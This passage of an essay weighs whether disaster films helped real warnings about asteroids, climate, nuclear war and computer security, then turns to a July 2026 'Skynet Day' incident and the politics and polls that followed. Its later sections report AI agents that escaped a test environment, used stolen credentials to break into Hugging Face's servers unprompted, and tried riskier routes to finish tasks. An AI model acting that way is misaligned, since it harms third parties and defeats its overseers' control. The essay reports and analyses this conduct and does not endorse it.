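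To test for embarrassment, the researchers could tell half the readers that their answers were private and the other half that they would have to defend them to a group. If the Terminator picture lowered support only among people who expected an audience, that would fit the idea that officials and grantmakers avoid the subject for fear of looking foolish. Asking everyone the same questions again two weeks later would show whether the picture's effect fades or grows.

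The Terminator picture should lead fewer people to open the story if the trivialization charge is right, and more if the familiarity claim is right. If the picture raised estimates of the danger without improving anyone's understanding, that would somewhat support the exaggeration charge. The results might also be mixed, since a famous film could easily attract readers and also lower their opinion of the researchers. Newspapers and safety writers would then have good reason to disagree about using it.

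The experiment would need to be much larger than most of those described so far. To have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference between two versions, such as 50% support against 45%, researchers would need about 1,600 readers per version, or roughly 6,300 for all four. They should also ask readers about a week beforehand how worried they are about AI, because the picture might make sceptics laugh and frighten people who were already concerned. Checking for effects of that size separately in the more and less worried halves of the sample would take about 12,500 readers.

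## Whether earlier disaster films helped real warnings

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment, so people who think films help a warning often point to films about other dangers. skluug used asteroids to defend the Terminator comparison, and some historians credit a television film with helping to end the Cold War. But a government that acts soon after a film comes out may have been about to act anyway, so judging a precedent requires some idea of what people would have done without the film.

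### Asteroids

The asteroid example comes from a podcast interview with Ord, which skluug quotes. Ord recalled that people saw news of a comet hitting Jupiter, and that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* then "made quite a splash in the public consciousness". Around the same time, astronomers got support from both American parties for their work on asteroids. Ord didn't say that the films had caused this support, and he doubted that people working on other risks could repeat the success.

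Both films came out in 1998, when much of the work was already under way:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1990 | A House of Representatives committee asks NASA to study how to find more asteroids |
| 1992 | NASA's study proposes a worldwide search with telescopes |
| July 1994 | The comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hits Jupiter, and the House science committee asks for a plan to catalogue large asteroids within ten years |
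| 1995 | NASA's advisers deliver the plan |
| March 1998 | Astronomers announce that an asteroid might come very close in 2028, then withdraw the warning a day later |
| May 8, 1998 | *Deep Impact* opens |
| May 21, 1998 | NASA tells Congress it aims to find 90% of large near-Earth asteroids within ten years |
| July 1998 | *Armageddon* opens, and NASA sets up an office for near-Earth objects |

Congress had asked NASA for help twice before either film opened, and several telescopes were already searching. Supercluster also dates the start of NASA's observation programme to just before the films, and traces it to an asteroid that came within half a million miles of Earth in 1989 and was noticed only eight days later. NASA made its public commitment 13 days after *Deep Impact* opened, and the studios had been advertising for months, so the films may have slightly hastened or strengthened it.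 NASA would probably still have searched for asteroids without them.

*Meteor*, a 1979 film with Sean Connery, is an older, rough comparison. *The students who developed a plan to stop Armageddon* (Degroot, 2025) describes how students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology drew up a plan in the 1960s to stop an asteroid from hitting the Earth. Their work helped inspire the film, which flopped, and no tracking programme followed. It came out a year before scientists proposed that an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs, and 15 years before anyone watched a comet hit a planet. People who look for precedents tend to overlook films like *Meteor* in favour of those that preceded a success.

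Asteroid researchers also had trouble being taken seriously. Scientific American's *Are We Doing Enough to Protect Earth from Asteroids?* describes a "giggle factor" that plagued them because an apocalypse from space seemed to belong in films. Officials began to take the threat more seriously soon after the 1994 comet impact, which suggests that a real event did more than fiction to make the subject respectable. Fiction did contribute a name, though. NASA's 1992 study called its proposed search Spaceguard, after a system in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama*.

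The films' solution also differed from the real NASA's. In *Armageddon*, NASA finds an asteroid the size of Texas 18 days before it will hit and sends oil drillers to bury a bomb in it (Howells, 2021, *"Just Nuke 'Em!" Planetary Defense in the Movies*). Real astronomers wanted to find asteroids decades before they could hit. According to Busiek, they now think they are tracking more than 95% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across.

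The films may have helped keep the subject popular. Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi* reports that when NASA asked for $40 million for an asteroid-hunting space telescope in 2022, Congress gave it $90 million. But by then a meteor had exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people, which gave politicians a stronger reason to fund the telescope than *Armageddon* did.

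### Climate change

Researchers know much more about the audience of *The Day After Tomorrow*, because teams in several countries surveyed people when it came out in May 2004. In the film, global warming shuts down an ocean current and causes an ice age within days. Scientists took the possibility of a shutdown seriously, but an ice age could not arrive that quickly. Some climate scientists feared that the film would trivialize the subject and lead people to dismiss it, while others welcomed the attention. *Cinematic Arguments* (2006) quotes Wallace Broecker, who had linked ocean currents to abrupt climate change, calling the film "wolf-crying science" while admitting that no researcher would turn down such an opportunity.

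The American results were the most encouraging. *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), by the climate opinion researcher Anthony Leiserowitz, reports that 83% of people who had seen the film were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who hadn't. Viewers were also more worried and more supportive of climate policy. Leiserowitz surveyed national samples a week before the release and again four weeks later, with extra viewers in the second survey.

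People chose whether to see the film, as they did in the surveys of science fiction viewers, and Big Think points out that films with a message often attract people who already agree with it, though Leiserowitz adjusted for political and demographic differences. Only about 10% of Americans saw the film, so even if it caused the whole 11-point gap, it would have raised concern across the country by about one point.

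PIPA's *Eight in 10 Americans Support McCain-Lieberman Climate Change Legislation* (2004), a separate poll of 753 Americans that June, found that watching the film "did not significantly affect attitudes". This doesn't contradict Leiserowitz much. If one in ten respondents had seen the film, the poll included only about 75 viewers, and the margin of error for comparing them with everyone else would have been 10 to 12 points.

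For *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), Lowe, Brown and colleagues questioned 301 filmgoers in Norwich, England, immediately before and after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. About a quarter of viewers became more concerned, an eighth became less concerned, and the rest didn't change. Only 5% had come because they were interested in climate or environmental films, so the audience was not mostly people already committed to the cause.

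The same viewers thought they were less likely to experience climate change in their own lifetimes, with the average falling from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale. *Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004) compared the answers of 1,118 filmgoers in six German cities before and after the film. The share who called climate change "very probable" fell from 42% to 26%. Most of those who lowered their estimate moved only to "rather probable", and the share who thought climate change improbable rose from 9% to 11%. Altogether, 310 people lowered their estimate and 119 raised it.

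Reusswig and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggested that viewers had come in expecting slow warming, saw a sudden ice age, and became less sure about climate change because they doubted the film's version of it. The researchers called this explanation speculative, but only about 10% of viewers considered the film purely fictional, and about 80% thought it exaggerated a real scientific finding. Asked what they had learned, some viewers mentioned the role of the oceans, which was a sound lesson, but others mentioned the film's unsound ice age.

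People can become more concerned about a disaster while thinking it less likely, if they come to imagine it as worse. Suppose someone gives a disaster an 80% chance and rates its harm at 10. After a frightening film, they may give it a 70% chance but rate its harm at 15, which raises the expected harm from 8 to 10.5. Researchers who asked people only how worried they were about AI, or only how likely they thought a catastrophe was, could therefore misjudge a film's effect.

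The film didn't make most viewers fatalistic. In Germany, 82% thought its message was that people should prevent a climate disaster, and about 10% thought it was that they could do nothing. The Potsdam Institute's *Climate change à la Hollywood* (2004) attributed the differences in results between countries to their politics and culture. Germans already took climate change very seriously, so the film had less room to increase their concern and more room to raise doubts. The teams also asked different questions, which could explain part of the difference.

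The effects that researchers followed up were short-lived or uncertain. Of 99 Germans who gave their estimate three times, 48 called climate change very probable before the film, 30 immediately afterwards and 33 about four weeks later. Eleven of the Norwich viewers discussed the film a month after seeing it, and the urge to act had faded. One said it had affected them no more than any other thought-provoking film, and that a zombie film had left them wondering for about a month how they would survive. Neither study had a control group, so news coverage or the survey itself may have caused some of the changes. *How To Get Cli-Fi To Hit the Mark* (Bumpus and Auffray, 2024), a review of such research, concludes that climate films generally raise concern, but that very little evidence links them to changes in behaviour.

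The film led people to look for information about global warming. Leiserowitz and Philip Hart studied traffic to six websites on the subject and found that interest was higher from 10 days before the release until 19 days after. Organizations that launched their sites on the day of the release missed the first week or more of this interest. The Singularity Institute launched 3 Laws Unsafe the day before *I, Robot* opened that July, so it may have made the same mistake.

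The extra visitors and viewers' concern did not lead to a law. The PIPA poll found that 81% of Americans supported the targets in a bill to limit greenhouse gases. The bill had received 43 votes in the Senate in 2003, and a revised version received 38 in 2005. The revision included support for nuclear power, which put off some senators, so the drop doesn't show that the film backfired. But it is hard to argue that the film made the bill more likely to pass.

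### Nuclear war

On November 20, 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about people in and around Kansas City and Lawrence, Kansas, before and after a nuclear attack. About 100 million people watched it, according to Overpeck (2012) in *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'*. David Craig, a producer and media scholar who wrote a book on how the film helped end the Cold War, told GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023) that it reached more people than news programmes about the arms race did.

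*The Day After* had a large audience but a much smaller effect on opinion. For *Before and after the day after*, researchers telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, both before and after it aired. The film did not transform their views of nuclear war or defence, and no new movement against nuclear weapons followed. The one surprising change was that support for President Reagan rose, though many people had expected the film to damage his arms policy.

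Other researchers thought such polls gave the wrong impression. In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. They asked how much people thought about nuclear war and whether they believed their own political actions could help prevent it. A film could affect both without changing anyone's opinion of a particular missile, and most viewers already knew nuclear war would be terrible.

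The case for a large effect therefore depends mostly on one viewer, Reagan. He watched an advance copy at Camp David and wrote in his diary on October 10 that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". People who credit the film with changing his policy often quote that line, but in the same entry he wrote that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. That was already his policy, and he had said publicly in 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought.

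Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) notes that Reagan's administration still sent Pershing missiles to Europe after the broadcast. It also describes how Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that September, and how a NATO exercise in November alarmed some Soviet officials, who feared it might be cover for a real attack. In a publicity campaign that Powell describes, the astronomer Carl Sagan was also warning that smoke from burning cities could cause a "nuclear winter". Reagan did sign a treaty eliminating the Pershings and similar Soviet missiles in 1987, but by then Mikhail Gorbachev was leading the Soviet Union. The film may have strengthened Reagan's existing dread of nuclear war, but he had plenty of other reasons for it.

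### WarGames and computer security

The clearest case of a film leading to a government decision is *WarGames* (1983), which features an AI, although the decision had nothing to do with AI. In the film, a teenager looking for new computer games dials into a military computer that controls American nuclear missiles. He starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War, and the computer, which can't tell the game from reality, nearly launches a real attack. It stops after playing noughts and crosses against itself and learning that some games have no winner.

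Fred Kaplan describes Reagan's response to the film in *Dark Territory*, a 2016 history of cyberwar. Reagan watched it at Camp David on June 4, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, in a White House meeting about missiles, he described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. A week later, Vessey reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. Officials studied the matter, and in September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, the first presidential directive on computer security.

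The film prompted Reagan to ask a question, and people who knew the real computers answered it, so he was not generalizing from fictional evidence. Specialists could have answered it years earlier. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 about break-ins to shared computers, and the film's writers had asked him whether their plot was plausible.

The film probably brought the directive forward by getting the president to ask, since Ware's warnings had not led to such a directive in 16 years. The government might still have acted soon without the film. In the summer of 1983, news broke that a group of young people from Milwaukee had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, and Congress held hearings that September. A survey of the public would not have detected the film's effect on the directive, because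 it came through one powerful person.

Reagan's question could also have covered the computer's control of the missiles, but the directive dealt with protecting computers and communications from intruders. In 1983, experts could confirm that a stranger might get into a military computer, but they had no similar evidence that a machine might start a war by itself.

### Comparing the cases with AI

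The films had different amounts of help from the world outside the cinema:

| Danger | Real events before the film | Who vouched for the danger | Remedy in the film | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | A comet hit Jupiter | NASA and leading astronomers | Nuclear bombs | A search that NASA had already planned |
| Climate change | Measured warming | A United Nations panel of scientists | None in time | More concern among viewers, but no American climate law |
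| Nuclear war | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Governments and scientists | None | Little change in opinion |
| Computer break-ins | Break-ins by the military's own testers | Advisers to the Pentagon | None for break-ins | A presidential directive |
| AI takeover (*The Terminator*) | None | No established scientific body | Fight the machines | No comparable policy for decades |

Real events seem to matter a good deal, but they aren't enough. Hiroshima was already well known when *The Day After* aired, and the film still changed few opinions. The comet mattered partly because it was new and astronomers could explain what the same impact would do to the Earth. For most of the time since *The Terminator*, people warning about AI had no comparable event to point to, though the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents may be one.

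Expert backing is also stronger than it was in 1984, but still divided. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and about 30 countries support, discussed loss of control over AI in its first full edition in 2025 and said that experts disagreed widely about how likely it was. Vessey could give Reagan a clear answer within a week, but an official who asked the same question after watching *Terminator 2* would have received several conflicting answers.

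Films don't seem to have needed to show the real remedy to help a warning. The remedy in *Armageddon* differed from NASA's, and *WarGames* didn't show how to keep intruders out of computers. It helped more that specialists had a workable response ready when officials became interested. For asteroids, that response was a telescope survey costing a few million dollars a year, which threatened nobody's business. Climate policy would have raised energy costs, and it stalled even though most Americans supported it.

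AI resembles climate change more than asteroids in this respect. Slowing or banning the most advanced systems would cost companies a great deal, and governments would have to trust one another to comply. Ord's doubt about applying the asteroid success elsewhere is therefore reasonable. A new *Terminator* film might lead a president to ask whether Skynet could really happen, but the president's advisers would still have to agree on a response.

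## The "Skynet Day" incident and the political argument of autumn 2026

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment onto the internet while the company was testing how well they could hack. They broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models, though nobody had told them to attack it.

People who warn about AI could now point to a real event, as asteroid researchers had pointed to the comet that hit Jupiter. But journalists and politicians kept discussing the danger in terms of *The Terminator*.

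### The film as a forecast

Kellman and Bahr (2026), in *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, reported for the Associated Press on July 26 that "Skynet Day" had become shorthand for July 22. They began by joking that James Cameron did warn us, and wrote that Skynet, once pure speculation, now looked more like a forecast of what OpenAI's agents had done. They don't name anyone who had used the phrase, so their story is weak evidence of how common it was.

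Kellman and Bahr also gave reasons to doubt their own comparison. They wrote that the Skynet of the films was "not at hand", and that Cameron probably hadn't meant to warn anybody, since the idea supposedly came to him in a fever dream. A correct prediction is a reason to trust someone's judgement only if they were trying to make one.

Most of the film's details were also wrong. Skynet ran America's defences and started a nuclear war, whereas OpenAI's agents were taking a test and broke into another company's computers. In both cases AI did something its makers had not intended, but that happens in most films about dangerous AI. Suppose the AI escapes human control in 90 out of 100 such films. Any real escape will then match 90 films, and a journalist can present the most famous one as a prophecy.

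Yudkowsky has a better claim to have predicted this, because in 2001 he thought it fairly realistic that an AI could take over the world's poorly secured computer networks. The agents did exploit weak security, though on a smaller scale.

Kellman and Bahr had better grounds for calling the break-in a "told-you-so moment" for researchers who had warned about AI for years. Many of them had argued that a capable machine might do harm as a means to some ordinary goal. In *Forget Skynet*, an article for the entertainment site Den of Geek, Rojas (2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation found that some agents gave up on tasks they apparently could not solve, while others, which put more effort into reasoning, tried riskier and riskier ways to finish.

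The incident is evidence about real AI systems, which no film can provide. An incident like this is more likely if capable agents tend to overstep when pursuing a goal, so it should raise our estimate of the odds that they do. It is much weaker evidence that AI could overpower humanity, which is far harder than breaking into one company.

The Associated Press story also covers military AI. It describes Lavender, an Israeli system that ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. The Israeli military says its analysts check the targets themselves. The story also mentions that an American general, Paul Selva, spoke in 2016 of a "Terminator conundrum" about machines that make life-or-death decisions. These examples involve armed forces using AI, which is also the concern of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. At Hugging Face, however, AI acted without instructions. Readers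 who see both dangers called Skynet might not notice that the two need different remedies, and that a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have prevented the break-in.

### Warnings and denials in September

The political argument began on September 8, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic. Franzen (2026) recounts the resignation in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, written for the technology site VentureBeat. Coxon said that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then gave a personal estimate that AI had a greater than 10% chance of causing human extinction within a decade. Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for AI companies and countries to cooperate in slowing the most advanced work.

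On September 14, President Trump called the recent concerns a "hoax" and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* (2026). This was an accusation of dishonesty, and Vice President JD Vance undercut it within about a day. He said on the All-In podcast that everyone he knew described Amodei as earnest, and that Amodei's concern was not cynical.

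Vance still opposed what Amodei wanted. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that he called AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" and said that Americans "should not be scared". *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (Times of Oman, 2026) quotes the podcast at greater length. Vance paraphrased industry leaders as saying that they had built Frankenstein and that the solution was a world government for AI. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he told them. If it was too late for that, he said, they should build defences and share them with the companies asking for them.

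Vance's argument doesn't depend on the novel. People who make something dangerous are responsible for it, whether or not a government has told them to be careful. The weakness of his advice is that if one company stops, its rivals can continue, which is presumably why Amodei asked for cooperation between companies and countries. Sharing defences is also harder than it sounds, because a tool that finds flaws in software can also help attackers.

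Vance had used another frightening image earlier in the month. *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (Lotz, 2026) reported that remark on September 2. He had therefore used the images of a monster and a dark spiritual force himself before he complained that Americans' picture of AI came from science fiction.

### Lowry's lesson from the film

In his column *Will AI destroy humanity?*, which Jewish World Review published on September 14, Rich Lowry treated *The Terminator* as a past case that people have learned from. He argued that they are unlikely to give AI control of nuclear weapons because they have seen how the film ends.

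Films can change what people do. *WarGames* led Reagan to ask a useful question, and a general who remembers Skynet might be more reluctant to automate a missile launch, which would make the plot of *The Terminator* less likely to come true.

But Lowry was selective about which lessons he took from the film. He suggested that people could presumably unplug or contain an AI that had no body, then noted in brackets that Skynet turned on humanity after people tried to deactivate it. If the film should teach audiences about nuclear weapons, it should also teach them that unplugging an AI can go badly. It isn't evidence for either lesson, because its writers invented both. The coffee robot argument is a better guide to whether an AI might resist being unplugged.

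The July break-in also exposed a gap in his argument. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's servers, which the company had not given them control of. Similarly, a decision never to give AI control of missiles wouldn't protect people from an AI that took control without permission. The incident doesn't show that AI could reach nuclear weapons, which are presumably much better protected than a startup's servers. Lowry agreed that people would need to protect weapons and biological laboratories from cyberattacks that use AI, but he expected this to matter "years from now".

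He was right to ask how a hostile AI would kill everyone, since anyone who estimates the chance of extinction should be able to describe some plausible routes to it. The passage he quoted from Coxon, about systems that could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources", describes how an AI might gain power but not how it would then kill everyone. He considered nuclear weapons, killer robots and a virus, and found none of them convincing, but that does not rule out other routes.

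Lowry also doubted that a chatbot that gets the New York Yankees' roster wrong could bring about an apocalypse. He conceded that AI companies had much more powerful models, and events in July had shown that AI can be good at breaking into computers even if it makes mistakes about baseball. His strongest argument was that the United States could not trust China to keep an agreement to slow down, so Americans would "still get Skynet, only with Chinese characteristics". That is a serious objection to an agreement, but it is not evidence about how dangerous AI is. The joke also depends on someone being able to build Skynet, which Lowry treats as implausible in the rest of the column.

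### What Vance denied

On September 29 the White House announced an executive order on AI, which the administration now called "super intelligence", and an agreement with the industry. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. According to *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (IANS, 2026), he said that a lot of Americans associate AI with Skynet and imagine terminators taking over the country's nuclear weapons and robots running around killing people. "And that's just not gonna happen," he said.

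Vance is very probably right that it won't happen like that. But he had described the worry as if it were only about the film's plot, so denying the plot seemed to answer the general danger. As Yudkowsky's point about added details implies, refuting one detailed plot barely lowers the probability of catastrophe. Hubinger's estimate was for extinction by any route, and Vance gave no reason to think that people would keep control of AI. Eden had complained in 2016 that critics of AI risk refuted films instead of arguments, and Vance's remarks at the White House fit that complaint.

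A defender of Vance could reply that he was talking about the public, not researchers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) gives this reply some support, since its September poll found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released the day after he spoke, found that 52% of all respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents doing so by themselves and 12% gave no opinion.

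Vance's separate point about cyber risks was better. He called hacking the most obvious harmful use of advanced models so far and wanted companies to have stronger tools to defend themselves. People who fear an AI takeover can agree with this, because better security protects against both criminals and AI that acts on its own.

However, he described the danger as AI that helps human hackers, and contrasted it with Skynet. The July incident was a cyberattack that no human hacker was directing, so it fits neither side of that contrast. Someone who takes the cyber risk seriously therefore already has a reason to ask whether AI will stay under control.

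Vance also thought that competition and existing product liability law might be enough to make companies careful. Liability should discourage ordinary failures, since a company that causes a break-in may have to pay for it. It works less well for very large failures, because a company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that even if it causes $100 trillion of damage, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Vance said the government should try what had worked in the past and add to it if it failed. That is sensible if small failures come first and give people time to respond, but it offers no protection if the first serious failure is irreversible.

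### Polls before and after July

Americans were worried about AI catastrophe both before and after the break-in. YouGov asked about it in March 2026, and Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presented a poll for The Argument that finished seven weeks before "Skynet Day". Afterwards, Franzen reported a result from the polling firm Blue Rose Research, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported one from Politico. The figure in the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) and the 63% in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) apparently come from the same Politico poll.

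| Date | Reported by | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | YouGov | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| May 29 to June 3 | Jain | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| About September 9 | Franzen | Advanced AI is likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually | 64% |
| Mid-September | The Express Tribune | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
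| September 30 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The 27% and 73% figures don't show that fear nearly tripled over the summer, because the pollsters asked different questions. A person who gives extinction a 5% chance would not call it likely, but might be concerned about it. Blue Rose's figure is also in doubt because ITIF, the think tank that had warned policymakers about science fiction films, has criticized the firm's AI polling for leading questions.

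Repeated questions are more informative. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and September 2026. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Both groups had grown up with the same films, so the films alone can't explain why only liberals became more worried. Politicians and news outlets are more likely causes. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll taken September 18 to 21.

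In September, 53% of Americans polled by Quinnipiac thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from when it asked the same question in March. If the summer's events made people more afraid of catastrophe, they don't seem to have worsened opinions of AI in daily life. Concern about AI had also been growing for years. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a late-June survey that already showed the increase, so any difference between early summer and September probably includes some of that older trend.

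None of these polls included a question about whether films had influenced people's answers. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes closest. In that survey, 1,128 Americans picked up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. "Robots / artificial intelligence" got 16%, a zombie apocalypse 3% and an alien invasion 2%. Zombies and aliens have also appeared in many films, so appearing often in films is evidently not enough to make people consider a danger likely.

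The wording of the question matters here too. When an earlier YouGov poll asked about each danger separately, 25% of Americans thought an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 44% thought the same of AI. In that poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Using AI may have made frequent users more worried, or they may have differed from other people in age or interests.

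Even a better poll question could not separate the effect of films from the effect of events, because there is no comparable group of Americans who heard the news without knowing the films. Suppose the July break-in would have raised concern by 10 points among people who had never heard of Skynet, and that people who know the story react twice as strongly. Nearly all Americans know it, so a poll would show a rise of about 20 points. It would show the same rise if films made no difference and the break-in itself was twice as alarming.

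The timing makes this worse, because some people read articles about the break-in that called it "Skynet Day", so they encountered the event and the film together. By the September polls, they could also have heard Coxon, Amodei, Trump and Vance. Pollsters could have learned more by giving half their respondents the Associated Press story and the other half the same story without its references to the films.

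In the poll in The Argument, 25% of voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction but did not name it as one of their two most important issues. This looks like the attitude of the Budapest students, who placed such disasters a century or more away. It might be trivialization, if films have taught people to think of the end of the world as entertainment. The voters might also have thought the danger was remote, or that no politician could do anything about it.

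### HAL and Frankenstein instead of Skynet

Some writers that autumn responded to the Skynet comparison by proposing a better story. Rojas preferred HAL, the computer in *2001*, which has to give the astronauts accurate information but also hide the real purpose of their mission. In an early version of the screenplay, the controllers on Earth conclude that these instructions created an "incompatible conflict". On this reading, the crew die because they have become obstacles to the mission, not because HAL hates them.

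HAL is a better illustration than Skynet of how AI could become dangerous through its makers' mistakes, because conflicting instructions are an ordinary problem and don't require a machine to wake up. But HAL doesn't closely match the July incident. As Rojas describes it, some agents pursued a single goal too hard, while HAL was torn between two. Rojas's own everyday example fits better, in which a passenger asks a car to get to the airport as quickly as possible and doesn't think to add that it must not drive through a playground.

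Viewers who have never read the early screenplay could also easily see HAL's attack on the crew as self-preservation, as Zador and LeCun had in their Scientific American article. A writer who replaces Skynet with HAL still has to explain which part of the film is relevant.

*AI's Frankenstein Moment* (Luzzi, 2026), published in *Time* on November 24, argued that Mary Shelley's 1818 novel *Frankenstein* could help people understand AI and deal with it. The novel puts more of the blame on the maker than the *Terminator* films do. Victor Frankenstein brings a creature to life, is horrified by it and abandons it. But the creature starts killing because it is lonely and people have rejected it. Yudkowsky had warned readers in 2001 not to expect these human motives from AI.

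People also drew different lessons from the name. To Kellman and Bahr, the "Frankensteinian" question was what happens if the creation breaks out. Vance used the name to argue that AI companies should look after their own inventions and stop asking for regulation. Someone who wanted regulation could cite the same novel, because Frankenstein worked in secret and nobody could stop him.

Editors still liked pictures of menacing robots. VentureBeat illustrated Franzen's article with an AI-generated image of a robot staring at knives, although he tells readers not to worry about AI killing everyone. Franzen argued that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, and that people could use other AIs to fight back. He was more afraid of what people would do with AI. His claim that intelligence brings concern for humanity contradicts the orthogonality thesis,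 and readers can assess it without thinking about films. Franzen also describes growing up on science fiction, so the genre does not frighten every fan.

### Science fiction inside the AI industry

Most arguments about robot-uprising films concern their effect on the public, but in his October column Finn was more interested in the people who build AI. He pointed out that when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced a new version of ChatGPT, he referred to *Her*, a 2013 film in which a man falls in love with his AI assistant. Finn also mentioned AI researchers who laugh nervously as they joke about creating Skynet.

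Finn thought the industry had misread these stories. He struggled to understand how anyone could treat *The Terminator*, or even *Her*, as something to aspire to. He connected this with a contradiction that the historian Jill Lepore explores in a recent book. People who promote AI say it is incredibly dangerous, but also that they must build it as quickly as possible. Finn replied that the rise of AI only seems inevitable, and that it results from choices people make.

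His evidence of misreading is weak. Altman could admire the assistant in *Her* without having missed the sad parts, and researchers who joke about Skynet may be showing that they remember the warning. Carpenter had suggested that such jokes help specialists feel part of a group. A simpler explanation for the contradiction may be that a company that expects its rivals to build dangerous AI anyway sincerely prefers to build it first.

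Even so, Finn's examples are a problem for Lowry's argument, which assumes that people who have seen *The Terminator* will know not to repeat its mistakes. The researchers who joke about Skynet know the story, and they have kept building more capable AI.
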